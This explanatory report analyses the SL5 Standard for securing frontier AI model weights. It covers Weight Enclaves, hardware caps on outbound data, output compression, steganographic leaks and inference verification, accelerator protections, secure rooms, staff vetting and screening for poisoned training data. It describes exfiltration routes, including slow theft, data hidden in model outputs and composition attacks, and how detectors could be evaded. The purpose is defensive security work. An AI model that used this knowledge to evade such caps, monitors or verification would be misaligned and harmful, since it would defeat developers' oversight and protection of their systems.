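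Version 0.1 also does not require a developer to activate SL5 when a particular event occurs, such as a model reaching a certain level of ability, so the developer decides whether and when to do so. The Task Force thinks that, on the current path, AI companies will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. A developer that waited for clear evidence of that automation would then take up to six more months to activate SL5, during which its most valuable model would be less well protected.

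## How the SL5 Standard isolates stored weights

The SL5 Standard keeps the weights of a covered model in Weight Enclaves inside the SL5 Network. Only approved code runs in the enclaves, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them. Four entries in the overlay produce this design:

| Control | What NIST requires | Values that SL5 sets | What SL5's guidance adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7, Boundary Protection | Control traffic at the outer boundary and at key internal ones; put public-facing parts on separate subnetworks; connect to outside networks only through controlled gateways | Public subnetworks: not applicable | No external network connections |
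| SC-7(21), Isolation of System Components | Isolate the components that the organisation chooses, for the functions it chooses | Components: Weight Enclaves. Functions: training, inference, fine-tuning, mechanistic interpretability and anything else that needs direct access to weights | One facility per enclave, and no direct network links between enclaves |
| CM-7(5), Authorized Software | List the programs that may run, block all others and review the list regularly | None | Only tested and signed code in enclaves, and no interactive coding there |
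| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | Prevent exfiltration and test for it regularly | None | A hardware limit on outbound data |

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour.

### No external connections

Without external connections, an attacker on the internet would have no login page or gateway to attack, so they would need an insider, a tampered component, poisoned incoming data or physical access.

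The SL5 Network can still span several sites, including remote offices. A researcher in San Francisco could send requests to a covered model in another state over an encrypted link, but she could not open a web page on the same computer. Any public dataset or software library she wanted would first have to pass through the staging area that AC-4 requires.

The guidance for SC-7 does not cover how approved results leave the network. A developer will sometimes need to publish a paper or release a less sensitive model that it built on the network. Whatever route it creates will be an obvious target, so a later version of the standard should specify that route.

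### Weight Enclaves

The Task Force names Weight Enclaves in SC-7(21), which prevents a developer from choosing less important components to isolate. The accelerators that train or run a covered model go inside an enclave, as do tools that study its internal calculations. Staff computers and less capable models stay outside. SC-32 (System Partitioning) requires the enclaves to be physically and logically separate from the rest of the network. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether physical separation means a separate rack, room or building.

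The SL5 Standard's parameter value describes the enclaves as "air-gapped subnetworks", but its guidance allows code and API traffic to cross the boundary. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.) An enclave is therefore isolated from the outside world but still connected to the SL5 Network around it. An assessor who took "air-gapped" literally would have to fail every enclave that answered requests, so the Task Force should reword the value.

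With this arrangement, a thief must cross two boundaries to steal the weights. Someone who took over a researcher's computer could send requests to the model but not read its weights. Even after copying the weights out of the enclave, a thief would still have to get them off a network with no external connections.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design for facilities that only run finished models. It uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified. According to RAND, developers could build such centres now with proven technology. But the design requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that trains and studies models changes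 its software constantly, so SL5 needs a way to admit new code.

### Approved code only

The Task Force leaves both blanks in CM-7(5) open. Instead, under its guidance, the developer tests code against the threat of attack by a state, then signs it cryptographically before deploying it to an enclave.

Suppose a researcher wants to find out which parts of a covered model respond to false statements. She writes a script and tries it on a smaller model elsewhere on the SL5 Network. Once the script has been tested and signed, it runs in the enclave and returns its results. If it crashes on the covered model, she cannot open an interactive session to see why. She has to fix the script outside the enclave and have it tested and signed again, so a one-minute correction could take much longer.

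The same delay would hinder a thief who had her password, because a command to copy the weights would also need testing and signing. This protection depends on whether the people and tools testing the code can recognise a harmful script. The standard also requires the accelerators to verify signatures themselves.

When covered models write experiments without full human review, those experiments run outside the enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. This keeps unreviewed code away from the weights, but the code for each experiment must first leave the enclave, which uses some of the limited outbound bandwidth.

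### The hardware cap

The Task Force uses SC-7(10) to add RAND's proposed limit on outbound data to the overlay. The overlay's guidance calls for a physical cap on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. NIST's AI outline instead applies SC-7(10) to leaks through a model's answers.

A hardware cap holds even if an attacker controls every computer in the enclave and nobody notices the theft, whereas a software cap would fail if the attacker took control of the software that sets it. Thiergart and colleagues also call for traffic monitoring and incident response, but they rely on the cap if those measures fail.

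*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how a developer might build an upload limit. The outgoing cables would be physically unable to carry data faster than the limit. Optical splitters would also send copies of the traffic to several independent counters, some made by different manufacturing processes in case one type of chip had a backdoor. The system would have to count every outgoing bit, including message headers, and stop attackers from signalling through the timing of messages.

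At least one developer has begun limiting outbound data. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security controls it applied with the launch of Claude Opus 4. The bandwidth controls rely partly on security systems that detect unusual bandwidth use and can then block the traffic. Anthropic designed the protections mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers and expected to lower the limits over time. It also reported that, as a side benefit, setting limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems.

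### Calculating the cap

Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the cap. They tell developers to base it on the size of the model and their own threat model, and they list specific thresholds as an open question. The basic calculation is simple:

*cap = size of the weights ÷ shortest acceptable time for copying them*

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up 1 terabyte if each parameter uses 8 bits. If a full copy must take at least a year, the cap is

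*8 trillion bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 254 kilobits per second.*

The cap is about 32 kilobytes per second, which would let through roughly 8,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes per token. That is enough for about 160 AI agents that each produce 50 tokens per second.

A company automating its research might want far more. If it ran 30,000 such agents and sent all their output out of the enclave, it would need 6 megabytes per second, or 189 times the cap. Raising the cap to that level would let an attacker copy the weights in about 46 hours.

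The calculation assumes that the thief uses the entire cap all the time. This is pessimistic, since legitimate traffic would suddenly stop and someone would probably notice. Other assumptions are too optimistic:

- The weights may be compressible. If a thief could store each parameter in 4 bits and still have a useful model, a full copy would take six months.
- Several enclaves may hold the same model. A thief who took a different tenth from each of ten enclaves would finish in 37 days, so the cap should apply to all the enclaves together.
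- An enclave may also hold a smaller covered model. One with 100 billion parameters would leave in 37 days under the same cap, and would need a cap of 25 kilobits per second to last a year.
- The thief may not need everything. Someone who already had an earlier version might need only the changes.

The choice of a year is also an assumption. If a developer's models become obsolete in six months, a thief who needs a year gains little. But a state might still want a year-old model that could automate AI research, especially if the state had nothing comparable.

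Redwood Research suggests making slow theft harder by regularly shuffling the order of a model's neurons, which can be done without affecting its outputs. A thief who copied one piece of the weights in January and another in March would then have pieces that did not fit together. The thief would have to undo each shuffle inside the enclave, where someone might notice, or use more bandwidth.

### Are the necessary outputs small enough?

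The cap is practical only if a model's weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require alternative controls where it does not hold, but they do not name any.

Redwood Research estimated that the number of tokens generated by a developer's best model might be close to its number of parameters. Under Chinchilla scaling, a well-known rule for training models efficiently, a model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens of training data. A developer would be unlikely to generate vastly more tokens with a model than it used in training, because at that point it would make more sense to spend the money on training a better one. Redwood considered the ratio of generated tokens to parameters the main uncertainty in its proposal.

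The 30,000 agents would exceed that estimate. They would produce 47 trillion tokens in a year, or 47 per parameter, which would take up 189 terabytes as plain text. If all that text had to leave, the standard's premise would be false for this company.

Much of it would not. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth:

- **Strip out thinking tokens**, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. If these made up 90% of the agents' output, the remaining 600 kilobytes per second would still be 19 times the cap.
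- **Send only plans.** A covered model can design an experiment and leave a less capable model outside the enclave to carry it out. If each of the 30,000 agents sent one 500-token plan an hour, they would use about half the cap, even without compression.
- **Combine results inside the enclave.** Suppose an interpretability study records 10,000 internal values of 2 bytes each for every token. Recording a million tokens would produce 20 gigabytes, which would take about a week to export. A summary could leave in seconds.
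- **Move data-hungry systems into the enclave**, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary.

Sending plans saves the most bandwidth, but it loses some of the benefit of the better model. A weaker model may misunderstand a plan or write poor code, and a covered model would need more bandwidth to correct those mistakes.

Moving systems into the enclave conflicts with CM-7(5), the rule on approved code. Agents that write and run new experiments would use no outbound bandwidth if they did all their work in the enclave, but CM-7(5) would then require testing and signing each experiment. Running the experiments outside avoids this delay but uses up the outbound bandwidth cap. This conflict would affect a company with mostly automated research more than most, and such a company is the standard's primary use case.

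### Compressing what leaves

Compression can fit more data under the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to compress text from language models. In the lossless method, the sender and receiver use the same small model to predict each next token, and tokens to which the model assigns a high probability take very few bits to send. The method reduced chat text to 0.18 of its original size, and to about 0.1 when the model had small add-ons trained for particular topics.

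They also tried a lossy method, in which the large model first rewrites its answer as briefly as possible. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the text to between 0.034 and 0.039 of its original size, with little effect on accuracy. The table shows what such ratios would mean for the hypothetical company. It is based on Rinberg and colleagues' figure of about 17 bits per uncompressed token, and on the assumption that the agents' output compresses as well as the test data did.

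| How the output leaves | Bits per token | Needed for 30,000 agents | Agents that fit under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 48 megabits per second | 160 |
| Lossless, ratio of 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 megabits per second | 3,000 |
| Brief rewrite, ratio of 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.75 megabits per second | 10,000 |
| Redwood Research's optimistic estimate | 0.1 | 0.15 megabits per second | 51,000 |

Only the last row fits all 30,000 agents under the cap of 254 kilobits per second. Redwood Research reported a small experiment that got below 1 bit per token, but thought 0.1 bits per token unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write more predictable text. The company could still fit under the cap by stripping out 90% of the tokens and compressing the rest losslessly, but that would take about 250 kilobits per second and leave almost no room for other traffic.

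Rinberg and colleagues achieved the most extreme compression by adapting the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem, asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and uses the answers to revise its work. The large model's answers take up only ten bits. If the 30,000 agents' output came in 500-token answers, sending it this way would need only about 30 kilobits per second.

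The small model corrected 23% to 72% of its failures on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones, counting only problems that a larger model could solve. But much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, it corrected 7.9% of such problems when the large model answered the questions and 6.5% when the small model answered them itself. The large model could also see the correct solutions, which would not be available in real research. The method is therefore far from replacing full outputs.

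Thieves can also compress the weights, although Rinberg and colleagues note that weights are generally harder to compress than text. Other researchers are looking for more compressible forms. If a thief could shrink the weights to a quarter of their size, the developer would have to lower the cap to 63 kilobits per second to keep the one-year limit. Lossless compression of outputs, at about 19 to 1 compared with plain text, would more than offset the lower cap.

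Efficient compression also lets a spy with legitimate access to the model take out more useful information per bit, which the cap does not prevent. Even uncompressed text sent at 254 kilobits per second adds up to about 250 billion tokens a year, which could help a rival train an imitation.

### Verifying what leaves

A thief could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. Enough small leaks would add up to the whole model. In a comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reader of the forum LessWrong considered a 0.64-terabyte model that leaks 128 bytes per user session. The theft would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but about five months at a billion sessions a month.

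*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect weights being smuggled out in a model's output. A language model chooses each token using its calculated probabilities and a random number, which comes from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same model and seed can repeat the calculation and check whether it would have chosen the same token. A thief who hides data in the output has to change some tokens, and the server flags changes that normal variation cannot explain.

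Small rounding differences between machines can change a token, so some variation is unavoidable, and thieves can hide data in it. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with false alarms in under 1% of cases. In their example, the servers send out about a terabyte a day, and stealing a 1-terabyte model undetected would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

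Verification could allow a much higher cap. If thieves could use only 0.5% of the outbound data, stealing the weights would still take them a year under a cap of 51 megabits per second, and all 30,000 agents could send their output as plain text. But the developer would depend on the verification. If an attacker got around it, they could steal the weights in less than two days, which a hard cap is meant to prevent. A developer that wanted SL5's full protection would keep the low cap and use verification as an additional check.

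Rinberg and colleagues tested models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a frontier model. The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights and would have to be in a Weight Enclave. It checks only text the model generates, so a thief could still hide data in other traffic, such as logs or experiment results.

### Links between sites

A developer can connect the wider SL5 Network across several sites. The links between sites run outside its buildings, where a state might tap them, so SC-8(1) requires an inline network encryptor at each end to encrypt everything passing through. The encryptors must meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware and software. FedRAMP also requires validated cryptography, but Thiergart and colleagues deliberately set a higher level.

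SC-29, Heterogeneity, requires data to pass through at least two encryptors in series, made by different suppliers, so that an attacker who knows of a flaw in one still has to get past the other. The Task Force takes this requirement from the National Security Agency's "Rule of Two".

If each product had a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker could use, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. But the flaws may not be independent, because even the different manufacturers that SC-29 calls for could use the same chip or cryptographic software. NIST also warns in its discussion of the control that more variety makes systems more complex and mistakes more likely.

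Two devices in series also make the link less reliable, because it stops working if either one fails. An encryptor should fail closed, meaning it blocks traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. The standard also leaves open how to provide spares without weakening this protection, and whether Level 3 is good enough against states. NSA-certified Type 1 encryptors meet a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

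SC-8(5) adds a protected distribution system for traffic from a Weight Enclave, meaning that the cable is enclosed in hardened conduit or fitted with alarms. The requirement applies as soon as the traffic leaves the secure area, even if it is encrypted. This is practical between neighbouring buildings. But a covered model's answer to a researcher in a distant office is also traffic from a Weight Enclave, and nobody is likely to protect hundreds of kilometres of cable this way. The architecture summary describes these systems as being for nearby connections, so the Task Force may not have intended the requirement to cover long-distance traffic.

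### Moving weights and training across sites

Each Weight Enclave must be in a single physical facility. A developer may have enclaves at several facilities but must not connect them directly by network. A fast link between two enclaves would bypass the cap, because an attacker who compromised the link's equipment could move the weights out at the link's full speed.

Any transfer larger than the cap allows has to travel on encrypted physical media. A drive carrying 1 terabyte delivers in one trip what the capped connection would take a year to send, but it also puts a complete copy of the model in a vehicle. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" without describing them. Their guidance on dual authorisation helps because it applies to operations on covered models and suggests splitting cryptographic keys between people. A developer could send the drive and the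 parts of its key separately, so that a thief who stole only the drive could not read it.

This works well for moving a finished model to a second site, which might happen a few times a year. Training one model at two sites is much harder. In a common method, each site trains on different data and, after every step, sends the other site its gradients, which are the calculated changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, the gradients would also total about a terabyte at 8 bits each. One exchange would take a year under the cap or perhaps a day by courier. If a training step took ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between daily deliveries, and the two copies of the model could become very different.

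The Task Force accepts that its rules may make such training infeasible. It speculates that sites could instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and have couriers exchange gradients once a day. Reinforcement learning may suit daily exchanges better because the sites can spend much of their time generating attempts separately. But daily deliveries would give thieves regular opportunities, and someone with an early checkpoint and all the later updates might be able to rebuild the model.

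The case for keeping the ban on direct links depends on whether any long-distance connection, even one with several encryptors in series, can withstand a capable state. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their three main open questions. They ask for evidence on it, and for new ways to train across sites if the ban remains. Meanwhile, a developer choosing sites for 2028 or 2029 has reason to plan to train each covered model at a single site, because it could add links later if the Task Force relaxed the rule but might not be able to enlarge a site that turned out to be too small.

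## Accelerators, buildings, staff and suppliers in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard also has requirements for accelerators, buildings, staff and suppliers, because isolating the network does not protect weights from a spy with a key to the machine room or a chip tampered with at the factory. SP 800-53 already had a suitable control for many of these requirements. For others, the Task Force had to apply a control more broadly than its wording or rely on a separate document.

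### Protecting weights from the host

An accelerator normally trusts its host, the server that loads programs onto it and moves data in and out, so an attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights in the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the host, taps the links between chips, or physically attacks the hardware.

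The SL5 Standard starts from confidential computing, in which a program runs in a protected part of the hardware that other software on the machine cannot read. Data arrives encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts it. Before decrypting, the accelerator must cut off the host's access to the memory involved, and it must finish encrypting the results before it restores that access. Otherwise, the host could briefly read the data.

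SC-49, Hardware-Enforced Separation and Policy Enforcement, suits this requirement well. It has one blank, for the security domains to be separated, which the Task Force fills with the accelerator's secure environment and the host system. Under the guidance, the accelerator must control the separation, so even an administrator with full rights on the host cannot turn it off.

An accelerator must also prove it is genuine, because an attacker could otherwise swap in a device that records everything it receives. SC-28(3), Cryptographic Keys, requires protected storage for keys. NIST's example is the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip for computers, and SL5 extends the control slightly by putting the storage inside the accelerator. The manufacturer can build a unique key into each chip. Under IA-3, accelerators use these keys to identify each other before they exchange data, without relying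 on the host. They also sign a record of the firmware they started with, which another system can check before sending them weights. This process is called remote attestation.

### Links and code

FedRAMP and CNSS leave open whether SC-8(1) allows unencrypted links inside a cluster. The SL5 Standard requires accelerators in Weight Enclaves to encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. This rules out the unencrypted private networks that the draft HPC overlay accepts. It is less clear whether "chip-to-chip" includes the networks between servers, which large training runs also use.

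SL5 departs further from NIST's text on SI-7(15), Code Authentication. NIST requires an organisation to authenticate chosen software before installing it. SL5 requires accelerators to check the signature on all code before running it, including the small programs that perform single operations such as multiplying two matrices.

A broad reading has precedents. myctrl.tools' *SI-7(15) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* reports that FedRAMP applies the control to all software and firmware inside the system's boundary. The Aerospace Corporation's *SI-7(15)* recommends that spacecraft authenticate anything loaded into executable memory, including updates sent in orbit.

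The Task Force's guidance also covers composition attacks, which signatures cannot prevent. In these attacks, a compromised host combines approved operations to leak data. Suppose one signed operation copies data between areas of memory and another releases finished results to the host. Both have legitimate uses, but if the host ran the first on the weights and the second on the copy, the weights would leak even though every signature was valid.

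Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The accelerator's firmware could allow operations only in an approved sequence, or the developer could merge operations into larger programs (fused kernels) and verify that these don't leak data when run alone or in combination. Fused kernels don't require the chip maker's cooperation but may be more work for the developer. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* includes whether either defence is feasible for training, inference and interpretability research. Interpretability may be the hardest case, since researchers often want to run a sequence that nobody has tried before.

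### What current accelerators offer

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its Hopper accelerators, which include the H100. Hopper encrypts data travelling between the host and the accelerator, but according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance reasons. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's main memory is also unprotected.

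The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested four B200 accelerators in one machine and found that encryption reduced bandwidth by about 10% to 18%. For all-reduce, an operation that combines results from every accelerator during training, the rate fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of about 16%, although the paper's table gives 10%.

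If a training step spent 30% of its time on such exchanges and could not compute during them, it would take about 6% longer, so a 100-day training run would take about 106 days. Small messages are slowed more, with a typical delay of 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. This particularly affects mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model that may be on different chips.

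So SL5's encrypted links are available at a moderate cost, at least within one server. Blackwell falls further short of the other requirements:

| SL5 requirement | Control | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between accelerators | SC-8(1) | Available for NVLink |
| Memory that the host cannot read, under the accelerator's control | SC-49 | Available, but depends on a protected environment in the host's processor |
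| Only signed code runs | SI-7(15) | Verification depends on the same protected environment |
| Defence against composition attacks | SI-7(15), guidance | None |
| Tamper protection for processing cores and memory | SR-9 | Physical attacks are outside the commercial threat model |

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found a similar dependence on the B300, a newer Blackwell model. Its confidential mode relies on Intel's TDX technology to protect the processor side, and the host runs the software that controls the switches between accelerators. An attacker who knows of an undisclosed flaw in the processor's protection, as a capable state might, could therefore get at the accelerator too.

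Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that an accelerator can protect its memory without trusting the host's processor. The design also checks the sequence of operations, but it isn't a commercial product. Under SA-4 (Acquisition Process), developers are to put such features into purchase contracts while the chips are still being designed. The Task Force does not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

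### Secure rooms

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) is the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* adapts part of it in a section outside the overlay.

All hardware on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, which is a hardened, fully enclosed area. Areas with no network path to protected information are Black Zones, and a building can contain both. The rule also covers the places where people use the network, so a researcher's desk in a San Francisco office must be in a Red Zone too.

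The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must have no gaps and must prevent people outside from overhearing conversations. The standard bans windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block radio and optical signals. Pipes, ducts and cables must not weaken the enclosure.

Computers also give off faint electromagnetic signals that can reveal the data they process. Changes in the power they draw can reveal it too. Red Zones need radio shielding and conditioned power to prevent this, under government rules called TEMPEST. Wireless devices are not allowed.

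Sensors must cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm if protected material is in the open, and 15 if staff lock it in government-approved containers when they leave. Staff can't lock a running training cluster in a container, so a data hall would probably have to meet the 5-minute limit. A remote site would then need guards on or near the premises.

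The Task Force's claim that SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent is true of the detailed specifications for walls, windows and soundproofing, but less so of the protections they provide. PE-19, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-19 Information Leakage*, covers electromagnetic leakage, and the SL5 overlay uses its enhancement PE-19(1) for shielding. The overlay also uses PE-3(8) for double-door entrances that let people through one at a time. SP 800-53 also covers intrusion alarms in PE-6(1), but sets no response time.

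The Task Force put the building rules in a separate section instead of attaching them to these controls as guidance. This is more convenient for an architect, who needs all the rules in one place long before there is a system to assess. But because the rules have no control numbers, NIST's assessment guidelines have no matching procedures for them.

The SL5 Standard requires shielded racks for systems that process covered models in Weight Enclaves, but the details are in the guidance for SA-4, a control on purchasing contracts. An assessor who looked only at PE-19(1) could miss these details.

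The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) advertises up to 80 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so a rack rated at 80 lets through 100 times as much signal power as one rated at 100. Other makers' racks may block more. The room's shielding would also block some of what escapes the racks, which is a reasonable argument for the lower rack specification that the Task Force is considering.

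### Which rules apply, and who checks them

Developers need to follow only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705, which depends on whether they want to prevent just the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage, threats from autonomous AI and the theft of algorithms. Soundproofing, for example, does little to protect weights, because a terabyte of numbers is too much to read aloud, but it matters much more for algorithms, which a researcher can explain in a short conversation. RAND lists 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights in a report that extends its security levels to them, and considers them harder to protect than weights because they are spread widely.

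The standard does not list which rules belong to which subset, so two developers could build very different rooms and both claim to follow it. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is prototyping mock data centres in coordination with frontier developers, which may help settle what the rooms need.

The company's own chief security officer or site security manager then decides whether the building passes. If an inspection finds a badly sealed cable duct in a data centre full of new accelerators, every day of repairs costs the company money, so whoever makes the decision is under pressure to accept a temporary fix.

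Self-certification lets a developer start without waiting for a government sponsor, and the developer's security chief knows the site well. But later versions of the standard should require an independent assessor, who could check the same specifications without any new law.

### Five levels of staff access

PS-2, Position Risk Designation, requires an organisation to assign a risk level to every position. The US government uses three levels for national security positions, according to eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*. The Task Force uses five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the custodians of weights.

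| Level | Screening | What staff must agree to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background form, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | A standard non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Also giving notice of travel and acknowledging the dual authorisation rules |
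| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the company |

Monitoring also increases with the level. At the lowest level, the company periodically checks criminal records and audits accounts. At SenL-5, it closely watches how people use the most restricted systems.

The levels fit easily into PS-2, PS-3 (Personnel Screening) and PS-6 (Access Agreements), because NIST lets organisations set their own criteria in all three. But the overlay only outlines the levels. The full definitions and procedures are in a separate SenL Framework Document, which an assessor would also need.

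SL5's screening is unusually frequent. Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)* gives FedRAMP High's intervals as five years for a Top Secret clearance and ten for Secret. In April 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) replaced periodic reinvestigations of cleared contractor staff with an updated questionnaire every five years. SL5 is less strict than these intervals suggest, however, because private checks lack the government's records.

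### Two-person rules

Two SL5 rules require a second person. Under AC-3(2), at least one of the two people who approve an operation on weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. Under the guidance for PE-2(3), Restrict Unescorted Access, at least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit.

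The escort rule is hard to reconcile with the definition of a Red Zone. If 200 researchers use the SL5 Network, all their desks are in Red Zones. The company would then have to either raise all 200 to SenL-5, a level meant for weight custodians, or have custodians watch them all day.

The SL5 Task Force may be moving towards a narrower rule. Its updated text for PS-3, *Personnel Screening*, covers people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, who would be a much smaller group. But its *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 throughout Red Zones. It would make more sense to reserve SenL-5 for enclave rooms and let researchers at a lower level use ordinary offices unescorted.

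PE-2(3) also fits slightly awkwardly. From the control's list of conditions for entry, the Task Force selects "security clearances", then fills in its own SenL-5 level. An assessor used to government systems might object that a company cannot issue a clearance. The control's last option, which lets an organisation define its own access authorisations, would avoid that objection.

### The limits of private vetting

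The background form is modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US government clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Privacy laws may also restrict how it monitors staff, and the Task Force is unsure how much monitoring is feasible in states such as California and Illinois. Illinois regulates the collection of biometric data such as fingerprints, which a developer might want to use at Red Zone doors. The Task Force has also not decided how to screen people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad.

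Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited and that SL5 may require government help. A foreign intelligence service could give a recruit a convincing work history and coach friendly referees, and interviews might not expose this. A government could check the recruit's story against its own intelligence.

The updated PS-3 offers two ways to screen staff. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whether to clear them. The Task Force considers this the stronger option, but it needs the government's agreement and perhaps new legal authority. The other is the SenL system, which a company can run by itself. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for much wider government involvement, through a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities.

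Government vetting could delay hiring, exclude foreign researchers and give officials influence over whom a private company employs. It is easiest to justify for weight custodians, since there are few of them and a single spy among them could do great damage. The SenL system may be enough for most other researchers, who cannot read the weights.

### Suppliers

For suppliers, the overlay relies mainly on SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, 2022), which provides the detailed practices. Developers should examine critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They should keep lists of approved manufacturers, pass security terms down to subcontractors, and look into their suppliers' suppliers.

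SP 800-53 has controls for nearly all of this. The exception is SR-13 from SP 800-161, which requires a list of direct suppliers, what they provide and how critical each one is.

The guidance is more specific for accelerators. SR-5(2) requires developers to test a sample before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is good at detecting faults that affect a whole batch, but less good at detecting targeted tampering. If an attacker altered 10 chips in a delivery of 50,000, a random sample of 500 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. A backdoor in the design would be in every chip, but ordinary tests might not trigger it.

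SR-9(1) requires chip makers to protect against tampering during design and manufacturing. A developer can put this requirement in a contract but cannot easily verify that the chip maker meets it. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme might help with some components, but private companies can use it only if they are working for the government.

### Screening incoming data

Thiergart and colleagues treat external data as another supply chain, because a dataset can carry an attack as a chip can. AC-4(15) suits this well because it lets an organization specify the kinds of information to detect. SL5 applies it to anything a model might take in, including training data, prompts, code, images and audio. Developers set stricter thresholds for riskier material, such as training data.

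The standard also treats such content as malicious code under SI-3, which fits less well. Ordinary malicious code does something harmful when it runs, and a scanner can often recognise a known example. A poisoned document may be harmless text that changes a model's behaviour only after the model is trained on it, so a scanner may find nothing recognisable.

Screening this much data would be difficult even with a very good detector. Suppose a developer screens a billion documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned. A detector that caught 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would miss 10 and raise about a million false alarms. Reviewing all of those at one minute each would take one person about eight years of working time. The standard lets reviewers check a sample instead, but they would then see only some of the 990 poisoned documents that the detector caught.

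A real attacker would also design documents to evade the detector, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether the research they call for will solve this. As a partial remedy, SI-3(10) has developers record which detector version screened each piece of data, so that they can rescan it with a better one. The guidance does not cover what to do if the new scan finds poisoned files that a model might already have learned from.

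### Where the requirements fit

The table sorts the main requirements by how well SP 800-53 accommodates them.

| Fit | Requirements |
|---|---|
| An existing control fits | Encrypted links between accelerators (SC-8(1)); memory that the host cannot read (SC-49); hardware identity (IA-3, SC-28(3)); room shielding (PE-19(1)); staff levels and screening (PS-2, PS-3, PS-6); dual authorisation (AC-3(2)); most supplier checks (SR family); detection of poisoned data (AC-4(15)) |
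| The requirement stretches a control | Signature checks every time code runs and defences against composition attacks (SI-7(15)); shielded racks (SA-4); a company's own clearances and two people in every Red Zone (PE-2(3)); poisoned data as malicious code (SI-3) |
| The requirement needs a separate document | Room construction and alarm response times (ICD 705); full definitions of staff levels (SenL Framework Document); supplier inventory and detailed supply chain practices (SP 800-161) |

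The stretched controls are the easiest to assess wrongly. An assessor who followed NIST's wording for SI-7(15) would check that the developer authenticates code before installing it, and a developer could pass that check with accelerators that have no defence against composition attacks. With a separate document, the assessor would at least know that there is more to read than NIST's wording.

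## Standards that restate the full list

SP 800-171 is NIST's list of security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. It is a restated baseline, meaning that it lists every requirement instead of only the changes. The current edition is Revision 3, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024).

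The government calls this information controlled unclassified information (CUI), and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to safeguard it. Engineering drawings for a military part can be CUI. A developer's own model weights normally would not be CUI, although weights it trained under a government contract might be.

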